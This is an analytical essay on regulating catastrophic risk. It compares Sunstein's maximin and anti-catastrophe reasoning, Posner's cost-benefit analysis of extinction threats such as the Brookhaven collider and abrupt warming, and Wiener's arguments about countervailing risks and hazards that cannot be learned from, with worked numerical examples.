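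Maximin selects the option with the higher expected value only if the bad outcome is likely enough. Suppose there are two scenarios, one good and one bad, and the bad one has probability *p*. The cautious option gives up a gain *G* in the good scenario and avoids a loss *L* in the bad one, so it has the higher expected value if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently if *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). The table applies this threshold to Sunstein's two examples, and to a version of the first in which a disaster worth −1,000 replaces the −6.

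| Cautious option | Other option | Gain given up | Loss avoided | Caution is better if the bad scenario is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Ban | +$2 billion or −$10 million | $2 billion | $10 million | 99.5% |
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −1,000 | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |

The figures support Sunstein's intuitions. In the first two cases, caution is worthwhile only if the bad scenario is very likely, and in the third it is worthwhile even if the bad scenario is quite unlikely. A regulator with only a vague idea of the odds could decide all three with some confidence. But if she knew nothing about the probability, she would have no grounds for thinking it was below 99.5% or above 0.5%. Sunstein's test therefore works best when the probability can be bounded, even loosely, and is harder to justify when the odds are completely unknown, which is the case for which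 he recommends maximin.

The test also requires regulators to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires them only to rank the outcomes. Sunstein acknowledges that judging how much worse may be impossible when the outcomes are very different in kind, such as deaths in a pandemic and enormous spending to control it.

Comparing the options for one hazard at a time can still lead to bad choices when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or even a thousand possible catastrophes to which it can assign no probabilities, and as many hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Each costs a lot to eliminate. A society that followed maximin would spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, and eliminating just one of them might leave nothing for the disasters that were almost certain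 to happen. This is the reasoning behind the 2006 requirement that precautions not take resources away from more pressing problems.

Most people do not seem to follow maximin either. The students Sunstein surveyed for his 2006 work tended to reject it, and in one case 85.5% did. He later cited his surveys as evidence that people who have no probabilities treat the outcomes as equally likely. On that assumption, the option with outcomes of 10 and −5 is worth 2.5 on average and the one with 15 and −6 is worth 4.5, so someone who reasoned this way would choose the second option, while maximin favors the first. The students may therefore have assumed odds of their own, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would choose if they accepted that they had none. Sunstein also cautions that studies of people's intuitions may reveal little about what is rational.

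He finds some indirect support in experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods. Most rejected both Rawls's principle, under which inequalities must benefit the worst off, and the principle of maximizing average welfare. They preferred to raise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat dangers the same way, insisting on protection against outcomes below some minimum and otherwise weighing gains against losses. This would fit his exception well, since it gives special weight to catastrophe but not to small differences between tolerable outcomes. But the experiments were about distributing goods, and a minimum income is much easier to guarantee than protection against catastrophe.

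### From 2005 to 2024

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein tries to steer between wilful inaction and reckless overreaction, using terrorism and climate change as his main examples. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, described how worst-case thinking can end inquiry. If even the smallest significant chance of a nuclear attack on an American city requires action, officials no longer have a reason to find out how large the chance is. Maximin has the same defect if regulators can invoke it just because they have no probabilities, since they then have little incentive to look for any. Sunstein reduces this danger by asking for a range of probabilities first and turning to maximin only if there isn't one.

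Sunstein then became much more critical of maximin. In a November 2019 draft of his article *Maximin*, he called the rule, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it was likely to make people worse off. In the version that the *Yale Journal on Regulation* published in 2020, he changed the phrase to "not a good idea" and added pandemics to climate change and new technologies as areas where officials might be drawn to the rule.

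This is consistent with Sunstein's 2005 view that maximin is appealing whenever probabilities are missing, because the article is about regulation in general, where officials usually have some probabilities. He still found the rule attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is fairly likely. In the second, it is so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may justify eliminating it even at a very low probability. The third involves "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. In these three situations, regulators could reach the same answer by multiplying outcomes by their probabilities, as long as they knew enough about the tail. Only the fourth, Knightian uncertainty, requires a different way of choosing, and the Anti-Catastrophe Principle already covered it. Even there, Sunstein saw difficulties if removing the danger would be very expensive or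 would sacrifice very large gains.

Sunstein gave particular weight to what he called "miracles", meaning extremely large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. They are the counterpart of worst cases, and maximin ignores them. A regulator who blocks a technology because it might kill millions of people may also be blocking a cure that would save millions. This limit is stronger than the one on cost because it includes uncertain benefits.

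The publisher's description of Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) puts more emphasis on the case for the rule. On that account, maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate". By 2024 he had brought the two sides together. Sunstein now holds that maximin makes most sense for prudent regulators under pure Knightian uncertainty when three further conditions hold:

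- The worst case under one course of action is much worse than the worst case under the other.
- The possible gains from the two courses of action are not hugely different.
- Following maximin does not lead to extremely significant losses.

He presents these as the clearest case for maximin, not as strict requirements, and says the rule may also have a place in some harder cases. The article repeats almost word for word his 2005 sentence on why aggressive measures against global warming might be justified, but replaces global warming with artificial intelligence.

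The cost limit of 2006 narrowed the exception most. Under the 2005 statement, a government that could not assign odds to a catastrophe had a reason to pay whatever it took to eliminate the worst case. After 2006 it could refuse because the price was too high. Sunstein later considered possible miracles too, which narrows the exception again because a government can refuse a precaution that costs little today but might sacrifice a great deal later. The requirement that one worst case be much worse than the other is closer to a clarification than a narrowing. Sunstein had always reserved the principle for extremely bad outcomes, and a society that could expect a catastrophe of about the same size whatever it did would gain little from maximin.

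Sunstein's exception remains broader than the version he took from Rawls and Gardiner. Rawls wanted the chooser to care very little about what she gave up, whereas Sunstein asks only that the losses not be extremely significant. A precaution costing a rich country several billion dollars would probably fail Rawls's condition but could easily meet Sunstein's. He also ends the 2024 article more permissively than his conditions might suggest. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he says "well, so be it" if people end up taking too many precautions.

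## Posner: cost-benefit analysis for threats to human survival

Richard Posner uses expected value even when nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe, whereas Sunstein sets it aside in such cases. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and in the chapter "Public policy towards catastrophe" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner applies cost-benefit analysis to the worst disasters he considers credible. Where a number is missing, he guesses it or works backwards from the numbers he has.

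### Which disasters count

Posner's threshold for severity is far higher than Sunstein's. Wiener (2005), reviewing the book in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, reported that Posner means only disasters that threaten the survival of all humans or all life on Earth. A pandemic that killed 20 to 40 million people, as the 1918 influenza did, would not count, although it would easily meet Sunstein's threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths.

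Posner also includes low probability in his definition. In a passage that the economist Martin Weitzman quotes, Posner describes a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Read literally, this definition would exclude an extinction that most experts expected, though Posner would presumably want to spend even more to prevent it.

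Posner dismissed earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of species as too small, and he set aside self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent machines as decades away. That left four threats: a large asteroid, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and an attack with an engineered germ.

Posner does not keep to his own threshold when he analyses these threats. In his scenarios, a terrorist attack kills 100 million Americans and one asteroid strike kills 1.5 billion people, either of which would leave most of humanity alive. Abrupt warming permanently cuts economic output by 20%. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, wonders how a loss that small passed Posner's initial screening. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), an account of a seminar Posner gave on the book, gives a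 looser definition that includes threats to "very large parts" of the world's population.

The inconsistency makes little difference to the calculations, because cost-benefit analysis works at any scale. Posner begins his 2008 chapter with a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average, and concludes that warning systems would have been worth their cost. Like Sunstein's threshold, Posner's definition mostly identifies cases that he thinks governments neglect. He blames this neglect partly on short terms of office. A disaster with a 1% annual probability has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, so a politician who ignores it will probably face no consequences.

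### The modest precautionary principle

Posner calls the precautionary principle "too squishy" but adopts a "modest version" of it. In support, according to Parson, he cites evidence that richer people are not much happier, that they spend more and more on things they value largely because other people lack them, and that people are unwilling to gamble with a long and healthy life. Posner infers that further growth in consumption will do little for people in countries that are already rich, so extra wealth is unlikely to make up for any increase in catastrophic risk that comes with it.

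Plain cost-benefit analysis values a product at what buyers will pay, whether or not the product makes them happier. Suppose a new technology would bring rich consumers benefits worth $10 billion a year and add $6 billion a year to the expected losses from catastrophe. On these invented figures, the technology passes this test. If the additional consumption does only half as much good as the $10 billion figure implies, the benefits shrink to $5 billion and the technology fails. Sunstein's catastrophe premium can lead to the same decision by adding to the cost of the catastrophe instead of reducing the benefits.

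The principle should also lower the estimated cost of precautions, because much of what a rich country gives up for safety is consumption. It applies less to technologies whose main benefits are medical or go to poor countries, where more consumption still makes a large difference to people's lives.

Parson thinks Posner may well be right about wealth, but finds this version of the precautionary principle "barely less" squishy than the original. Posner does not specify how much to mark down the benefits of growth or say when he is doing so. Parson treats the principle in this form as a suggested bias in estimating costs and benefits, and guesses that the bias may be hidden in the estimates Posner uses throughout the book.

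### The price of extinction

Posner puts a price on extinction to compare it with the cost of preventing it. He takes the six billion people alive when he wrote, adds another six billion to stand for future generations, and values each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. He treats this as a minimum, and in the 2008 chapter he calls it "extremely conservative".

The estimate is conservative mainly because it uses a low value per life. Posner accepts about $7 million as the usual estimate for an American worker, and uses it for the 100 million deaths in his hypothetical terrorist attack. For risks below one in a million, he cuts the value roughly a hundredfold because people would pay almost nothing to avoid them. According to a Harvard Crimson article on the book, he reasons that most people would want an enormous sum, perhaps billions of dollars, to play Russian roulette, but have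 such trouble grasping minuscule probabilities that they would "ignore the risk completely and thus demand zero compensation for bearing it".

A person would pay half a cent to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of death if her life is valued at $50,000, and 70 cents if it is valued at $7 million. Posner notes that most studies of the value of life cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so they may not hold for much smaller ones. Parson replies that researchers could hardly measure choices over such small sums, and that a lack of data is not evidence for a lower value. He adds that people do not always ignore tiny risks. The Russian roulette comparison doesn't support Posner's argument either. People demand disproportionately more money as a risk of death becomes large, but in standard theory the value of a life is constant for risks below about one in a thousand.

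Wiener makes a similar objection. He notes that Posner recognized that economic theory does not support the lower figure and that the public may be wrong to disregard unlikely risks. Wiener suggests that a worldwide average might be around $1.5 million a life, and that at $7 million the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's total. Even that figure would leave out the loss of humanity itself, which Wiener considers different in kind from a very large number of deaths.

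The low value is also hard to reconcile with Posner's reason for using cost-benefit analysis. In *Anti-Prognostication*, Michael Stone (2005) observed that Posner had long defended the economist's assumption that people are rational, but now recommended the method partly to correct their confusions about catastrophe. Yet the low value is itself based on one of those confusions, people's tendency to ignore tiny risks. It also counts low probability twice, once in the value of a life and again when Posner multiplies the loss by its probability. This can produce bizarre results. Posner values the 1.5 billion deaths from a two-kilometre asteroid at $2 million each, because such a strike is likelier than one in a million. The total is $3 quadrillion, five times the value he assigns to human extinction.

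Posner says he only "supposes" the $50,000 figure, to show that precautions are worthwhile even if lives are worth so little. Wiener agrees that the low figure understates the case for protection. This defence works when a precaution passes the test, but not when it fails. In the 2008 chapter, Posner puts the annual chance of a collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid, which could wipe out humanity, at 1 in 75 million. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $8 million a year, which makes the $4 million that NASA was spending on mapping asteroids look only somewhat low. If it is valued at $42 quadrillion, the expected loss is $560 million a year.

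The allowance for future generations is just as arbitrary. Posner suggests that people might care equally about everyone living in the next hundred years, and at least a little about whether civilization survives beyond that. He proposes adding up the risk over the century instead of taking one year at a time. The chance of the ten-kilometre asteroid striking is then about 1 in 750,000, and he thinks it might be worth several hundred million dollars, or even several billion, to avert it. At that probability, his $600 trillion figure would justify spending $800 million.

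### The collider

Posner's fullest calculation concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some physicists had suggested that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert any matter it touched into more of itself. In the worst case, the Earth would become a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger. They concluded that it was slight but did not compare it with the benefits of the experiments.

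Posner applies cost-benefit analysis to the collider, which cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run over a planned life of ten years. He values its research at $250 million a year, a figure he calls a "wild guess". He assumes an annual probability of disaster of 1 in 10 million, which is between the estimates of two groups of physicists. Multiplying this probability by a loss of $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year.

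At a 3% discount rate, which Parson uses to reconstruct the calculation, the collider's benefits exceed its costs by about $420 million if the risk is ignored. The expected losses from that risk are about $510 million, so including them leaves a net loss of about $90 million. Posner concludes that the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

The collider fails the cost-benefit test by very little. Without discounting, the costs and benefits would both be exactly $2.5 billion. The result also includes construction costs, which the government had already paid by the time Posner published his book. Someone deciding in 2004 whether to shut the collider down should have ignored those costs. Without them, each further year of operation would bring a net benefit of $60 million on Posner's figures.

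The probability of extinction and the price put on it matter much more. The table shows how much the research would have to be worth each year to justify building the collider, using Posner's figures for the other costs and a discount rate of 3%. Parson attributes the lowest probability to a team at the European laboratory CERN and the highest to the Brookhaven team's revised assessment.

| Annual probability of disaster | Benefit needed if extinction costs $600 trillion | Benefit needed if extinction costs $42 quadrillion |
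|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $202 million | $284 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $260 million | $4.4 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven) | $1.4 billion | $84 billion |

Posner's guess of $250 million is enough in only one of the six cases. This does not necessarily make the argument against the collider stronger than he claimed, because the physicists' numbers are upper bounds on the probability of disaster. The physicists reasoned partly from the fact that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This shows that the probability cannot be very high, but it does not establish the actual value, and averaging two upper bounds does not produce a best guess. Parson adds that later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster is impossible.

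Posner would probably not have changed his mind, because he doubts that the research has any social benefit. He sees it as a way to satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early universe, and thinks their universities should pay for it. If the benefit is zero, the collider was a bad investment even with no risk of disaster.

### Inferring the probability from current spending

Posner had some estimates for the collider, but he says nobody can assign a probability, "high or low", to abrupt warming. About 11,000 years ago temperatures rose by some 14°F in roughly a decade, and he thinks a similar jump today would devastate farming and coastal cities. The climate is too complex for anyone to rule out such a jump or say how likely it is.

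His answer is inverse cost-benefit analysis, which is the expected-value calculation in reverse. Posner divides what the government already spends on preventing a disaster, *C*, by the loss it would cause, *L*, to get the implied probability, *P*:

*P* = *C*/*L*

If the government spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $100 billion, it is acting as if the loss had a 1% chance of happening. Anyone who thinks the chance is far higher has reason to suspect that the government is spending too little.

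Posner applies this method to bioterrorism. He values the deaths of 100 million Americans at $700 trillion, and raises the total to $1 quadrillion to account for wider damage. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which equals the expected annual loss if the probability of such an attack is 1 in 500,000 per year. That probability seems too low to him, but he gives no estimate of his own.

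To find the annual probability of abrupt warming implied by current spending, Posner divides $1.7 billion a year by a loss of $66.6 trillion, the present value to the United States of permanently losing 20% of its output. According to *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on his talk in Washington, he derived a probability of 1 in 388,000 and asserted that the true figure must be higher. The division gives about 1 in 39,000. Parson found the same error in the book. He also thought that Posner should have counted government spending on energy technology as well as climate science, and should have placed the disaster a few decades in the future. With those changes, the implied probability is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

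Parson estimates the real probability at 1 in 1,000 to several percent over the century, or between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000 a year. The corrected figure falls within that range. Spending might therefore be about right, or up to ten times too low on the most cautious assumptions, so Posner's confident verdict no longer follows.

Deciding which spending to count is a problem in other cases too. Reason magazine objected that intelligence work, military operations and medical research also protect Americans from germ attacks. It guessed that counting all of this spending would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

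Posner acknowledges that the formula has a more basic difficulty. It compares total spending with the total loss, whereas a government needs to know what additional spending would achieve. If $2 billion a year reduces the chance of a germ attack from 1% to 0.01%, the remaining expected loss is still $100 billion, but further spending may not reduce it. More laboratories working on defences would also mean more people who know how to make the weapons.

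Parson calculates how misleading this could be. Suppose that spending *E* reduces the probability according to *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how well the spending works. The best level of spending minimizes *E* + *PL*, the cost of prevention plus the expected loss that remains. At that level, Posner's ratio, *E*/*L*, equals *aP*, so it matches the true probability only if *a* is exactly 1. If money does little to reduce the risk and *a* is 0.01, a government spending the ideal amount will appear to be assuming a probability 100 times too low. Parson is fairly forgiving about this because Posner uses the method only to compare numbers that differ by orders of magnitude.

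The asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is such a case. Dividing annual spending of $4 million by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives an implied probability of about 1 in 750 million, while Parson puts the actual probability at about 1 in 250,000. No plausible correction would close that gap, provided that more money would buy useful protection. But astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid strike, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have given the same answer.

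When the odds of a catastrophe are unknown, the method lets a regulator compare them with a threshold, which is often much easier than estimating them. For abrupt warming, the regulator has to judge only whether the probability is higher than 1 in 39,000. This still requires some idea of the odds, so the method suits bounded uncertainty better than the complete lack of probabilities for which Sunstein recommends maximin.

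### Tolerable windows

Posner's other method for such cases is the tolerable-windows approach. The name comes from climate research, where analysts set limits on how much warming and how much expense they would accept, and then look for policies that stay within both. Posner uses the approach to find a reasonable range of spending when nobody can identify the best amount. Further precautions are clearly worth more than they cost when spending is below this range, and clearly worth less when it is above.

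Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and its annual probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Three programmes would each remove 30% of the original risk, the first for $2 billion a year, the second for $10 billion and the third for $40 billion. Each is worth between $3 billion and $30 billion a year, so the first is worth funding even at the lowest probability, while the third costs more than it is worth even at the highest. The government should therefore spend at least $2 billion and at most $12 billion a year, depending on whether the probability is high enough to justify the second programme.

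This avoids the main weakness of the inverse method because it looks at what each additional measure would achieve. But it needs more information, because the analyst has to know roughly how well each measure works and put some limits on the probability. Even the $2 billion might be wasted if the probability has no lower limit, and the $40 billion might be a bargain if it has no upper limit.

Posner expects an upper limit on what to spend in any one year, partly because rushed work is expensive. Building a defence against asteroids in one year would cost far more than building it in ten, because it would pull people and equipment away from other projects at short notice. A limit on current spending also leaves money for later, when people will know more about the danger and the best response.

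### Abrupt warming and insurance

For global warming, Posner recommends a tax on carbon dioxide emissions, intended mainly to push industry into inventing clean fuels and ways of removing the gas from the air. In his supporting example, there is a 70% chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss in 2024, and everyone will know in 2014 whether the loss is coming. Controls costing $500 billion could still prevent it then. At a discount rate of 3%, the expected cost of waiting is about $260 billion. If controls costing $100 billion today would speed up invention enough to halve the later bill, the expected total falls to about $230 billion, so modest early action is better. Posner's own discounted figures are higher but lead to the same conclusion.

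The example depends on a known probability and a guarantee that nothing terrible will happen before 2024. Posner then drops the guarantee and supposes an "unknown but not wholly negligible" chance that the loss will arrive in 2014, too late to prevent. He considers this a reason to impose strict controls immediately, and says that given risk aversion they may be "an attractive insurance policy". He does no calculation here, and with neither a probability nor a bound on one, he relies on a dislike of terrible outcomes. Sunstein does much the same, but he gives conditions for when that is reasonable, and Posner does not.

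### Whether it is one method

Posner's broadest claim is that a single framework can deal with all four threats. Parson agrees that governments neglect them and should do more, but thinks Posner reaches his conclusions through separate arguments about each. Parson calls the framework "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless". Posner uses the inverse method on disasters of very different sizes, and in each case it shows at most that the government should do more, not what it should do. He mostly stops using the framework when he discusses remedies. He gives no figure for the carbon tax and ignores a large literature on what emissions cuts would cost.

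Posner's departure from cost-benefit analysis is more serious on terrorism. He wants tighter control of research and stronger police powers, but he leaves the harm to civil liberties out of his analysis and relies on his belief that defenders of civil liberties exaggerate it. Parson, who has some sympathy for the proposals, objects that Posner should have been equally sceptical of the people who would use the new powers.

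Parson thinks that cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids and climate change, where the main question is how much to pay for safety. He doubts that it can settle disputes about terrorism or the collider, which depend on what kind of society people want, and suspects that people would use any numbers merely to justify a decision already made. This seems too pessimistic about the collider. A supporter who accepts the Brookhaven bound as the actual probability, and Posner's price for extinction, has to believe that the research is worth at least $1.4 billion a year, while Resources for the Future put federal funding for this kind of physics at $750 million a year. Supporters must therefore either reject the probability or defend the higher value. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for police powers, because nobody knows how much they would reduce the risk of an attack, and Posner does not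 try to put a price on the freedom they would take away.

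## Wiener: precaution where there is no chance to learn from experience

Posner's analysis left out the harm that stronger police powers might do. Jonathan Wiener has spent much of his career studying omissions of this kind. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), he and John Graham argued that regulators concentrate on one danger at a time and overlook how their measures affect other dangers. Wiener later applied the same thinking to catastrophes.

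### Weighing all the risks

Wiener distinguishes the target risk, which regulators want to reduce, from the countervailing risks that their measures create. Car airbags, for example, saved adults in crashes but killed some children. Measures can also have side benefits. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) noted that shutdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic could lead to depression and hunger but also reduce air pollution.

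Wiener gives several reasons why regulators miss side effects. The law often gives an agency a narrow mission, and other agencies deal with whatever falls outside it. Thinking through side effects takes time. The people who would suffer from them often have no voice in the decision.

Wiener aims to reduce overall risk, and he calls the right amount of protection "optimal precaution". Suppose a pesticide causes 100 deaths a year, and farmers who can't use it will switch to a substitute with its own dangers.

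| Restriction | Deaths from the pesticide | Deaths from the substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Partial | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 75 | 75 |

An agency that looked only at the pesticide would ban it, but the partial restriction saves more lives. If the substitute were only a third as deadly, the ban would be best, with 25 deaths. Optimal precaution can therefore be stricter or more lenient than regulators would otherwise choose.

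Real comparisons are harder because the risks also differ in timing, uncertainty and who bears them. No one can trace every side effect, so Wiener suggests investigating a possible effect only if the information is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh the expense and delay of getting it.

Critics have questioned the evidence for these tradeoffs. Wiener's CV at Duke Law lists two replies that he and Graham published in 2008 to Hansen, Tickner and a colleague, one of them about the empirical evidence. Wiener accepts that countervailing risks don't always arise and don't always justify rejecting a measure.

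### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

In a "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to overuse it, and together they may destroy it. In his 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener argued that societies often prevent such tragedies because they get warnings. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or agree on limits. He cited the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that societies can act on warnings even when a resource has no market price.

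Wiener suggested the name "tragedy of the uncommons" for disasters so rare and sudden that they may give no such warning. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he added that these disasters become more prominent as societies solve their commons problems. In his 2016 article on the subject, he attributes their neglect to the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

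The unavailability heuristic is the tendency to disregard a danger when no example of it comes to mind. It is the reverse of the better-known availability heuristic, the tendency to worry about whatever is easily recalled. Mass numbing means that people care intensely about one identified victim but don't care proportionately more about a million. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, slides for a 2010 conference in Paris, Wiener (2010) contrasted mass numbing, in which concern eventually falls as the number of deaths grows, with a catastrophe premium.

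Apollo 11's return from the Moon in 1969 shows how identified people can take priority over everyone else. NASA planned to quarantine the astronauts in case they brought back dangerous microbes. Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, recount that the recovery team opened the capsule's hatch in the ocean because the sea was rough and the cabin was getting hot. This released cabin air into the atmosphere before the quarantine began. The team protected three famous men from an obvious danger and accepted a tiny risk to everyone else, which may have been the right choice if the chance of lunar microbes was small enough.

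Underdeterrence is a problem of incentives. Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters. This explanation applies only to disasters that people cause, not to natural ones such as asteroid impacts.

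### Whether experts worry more than the public

The public often worries more than experts do about unusual dangers. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency compared public opinion with the views of its own specialists. Radioactive waste and nuclear accidents were among the public's main concerns, but the specialists didn't think either deserved a high level of concern. Wiener claims that this pattern reverses for the rarest catastrophes, which worry experts more than the public. His 2010 slides show the public's concern peaking at unusual but memorable risks and falling when the probability is so low that nobody has seen the event.

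Wiener's slides sketch this relationship without survey data, and the claim depends on which experts he means. People who study catastrophes in general may well worry more than the public, but specialists in a particular technology may not. For example, Wiener lists the strangelet among his possible tragedies of the uncommons, yet the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider thought the danger slight, while Posner, a judge, wanted more precaution.

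The public may also have another reason to ignore expert warnings besides a lack of memorable examples. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, modelled a group whose members all contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, and receive expert advice that they can't check. Although the expert cares only about the welfare of society, the members ignore the advice and act on their existing beliefs when there are many of them or the damage is not severe. Vivid descriptions of a disaster might overcome the unavailability heuristic, but they wouldn't make an unverifiable forecast more credible.

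### Uncertainty and the chance to learn

In his 2016 article, Wiener argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Most versions of the precautionary principle, by contrast, are about scientific uncertainty, and Sunstein's use of maximin depends on not knowing the odds.

Wiener thinks regulators can usually manage uncertainty by adapting. They can monitor the results of a policy and review it every five or ten years, or license a new drug or vehicle for a few users before allowing wider use. Great uncertainty makes this approach more attractive, because there is more to learn. The approach fails when the first serious error could end civilization or all life.

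Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) used a similar contrast to study how the prospect of new information affects prevention. They imagined two economies facing the same initial risk, but people in only one of them expect to learn more about it. Wiener's argument depends on whether people can learn from experiencing the hazard itself.

Suppose two new technologies each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first decade and another $10 billion in its second. If either is dangerous, it will do $1 trillion of damage in total. One would cause accidents costing $5 billion in the first decade and do the remaining $995 billion of damage in the second. The other would do all its damage in the second decade. The table shows the expected net benefit of each policy, without discounting.

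| Policy | Technology that gives warnings | Technology that strikes once |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it now | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it for both decades | −$80 billion | −$80 billion |
| Allow it, but stop after the first decade if there are accidents | +$18.5 billion | −$80 billion |

The two technologies carry the same uncertainty and the same possible damage, but regulators should try the one that gives warnings and ban the one that does all its damage at once. They don't need to know the odds to allow the first, because even if it were certain to be dangerous, society would gain $10 billion and lose only $5 billion before stopping it. The second is worth allowing only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 2%.

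The example supports Wiener's claim that uncertainty by itself is a poor reason for precaution. But it also shows that the inability to learn from experience isn't enough to determine whether precaution is justified. Regulators facing the technology whose harm would occur only once must still judge whether the chance of danger is above 2%, and they can't wait for experience to improve their estimate.

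If the early accidents cost $500 billion instead of $5 billion, trying the technology would have an expected net loss of $31 billion, and a ban would be better despite the warnings. The warnings would be useless if nobody could withdraw the technology once people depended on it.

Wiener makes his strongest case for precaution against disasters that might end civilization or all life. He thinks societies can handle regional catastrophes by combining prevention with learning. A pandemic that killed 200 million people would meet Sunstein's threshold for catastrophe, but the survivors could study it and prepare better for the next one. Wiener could still support expensive precautions against such a pandemic because of the expected deaths, but his argument about learning would add little to the case for them. His list of neglected risks is broader than this exception. In 2010 it included a global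 financial collapse, which would leave many people able to learn from it.

Research can sometimes reveal a danger that people cannot learn about from experience. Wiener notes that scientists can study the traces of past asteroid strikes and abrupt climate shifts, but they have no such record for a strangelet disaster. Astronomers can also spot an asteroid before it arrives. When research can reveal the danger in advance, Sunstein's option value is a reason to pause and investigate. Wiener's condition extends the case for precaution to hazards where research is unlikely to reveal enough in time.

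### The expected-value test and the multiplying scenarios

Wiener decides how much to spend by comparing the cost of prevention with the expected loss from the catastrophe plus a premium for risk aversion, rather than by using maximin. He proposed this in his review of Posner, whose value per life he considered too low. The premium resembles Sunstein's catastrophe premium, but Wiener gives neither its size nor a way to calculate it.

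He prefers this test to asking whether a threat is "real", because people who dismiss improbable threats as unreal repeat the neglect that Posner wanted to correct. Acting on a warning can be worthwhile even if the warning turns out to be false. If responding to each warning costs $1 billion and prevents a $100 billion loss when the warning is true, responding is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 100 is true.

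However, Wiener warns that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows as people consider lower probabilities. At Posner's price for extinction, $600 trillion, eliminating an annual risk of one in a million is worth $600 million a year. A government could afford to spend that on each of ten scenarios, but 10,000 scenarios would require $6 trillion a year, which it could not afford even though each precaution might pass the test on its own.

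Adding up the probabilities helps a little, because it limits the total worth spending, but it doesn't show which scenarios to spend it on. If 10,000 separate scenarios each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this year, the total chance would be about 1%. Anyone who thinks the total is no more than 1 in 1,000 must conclude that the scenarios are, on average, at least ten times less likely than stated.

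Wiener points out that if human survival has infinite value, the calculation multiplies an infinitesimal probability by an infinite loss, which makes it nearly impossible to set priorities. A plausibility threshold would exclude the most far-fetched scenarios, but he doesn't propose one, and he worries that any attempt to separate the plausible from the implausible will bring back the neglect of unlikely disasters. His test therefore needs a finite loss and at least a rough probability, although probabilities are hardest to estimate for hazards that nobody has experienced.

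### When the precaution could be the catastrophe

In the same review, Wiener considered how the precautions themselves could cause harm. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might make the collision worse, break the asteroid into smaller pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth, or bring back an alien microbe. He thought it would be "ironic and mistaken" to prevent one neglected catastrophe while neglecting the catastrophes that prevention might cause.

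Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A mission to deflect it would have a 90% chance of preventing a collision if one was coming, but a 2% chance of turning a miss into a hit. The mission would roughly double the chance of a collision, to 2.08%: 0.1% from failing to stop a hit and 1.98% from causing one. If the original chance was 50%, the same mission would reduce it to 6%. More observations of the asteroid's path could therefore be very valuable, if they left enough time to act.

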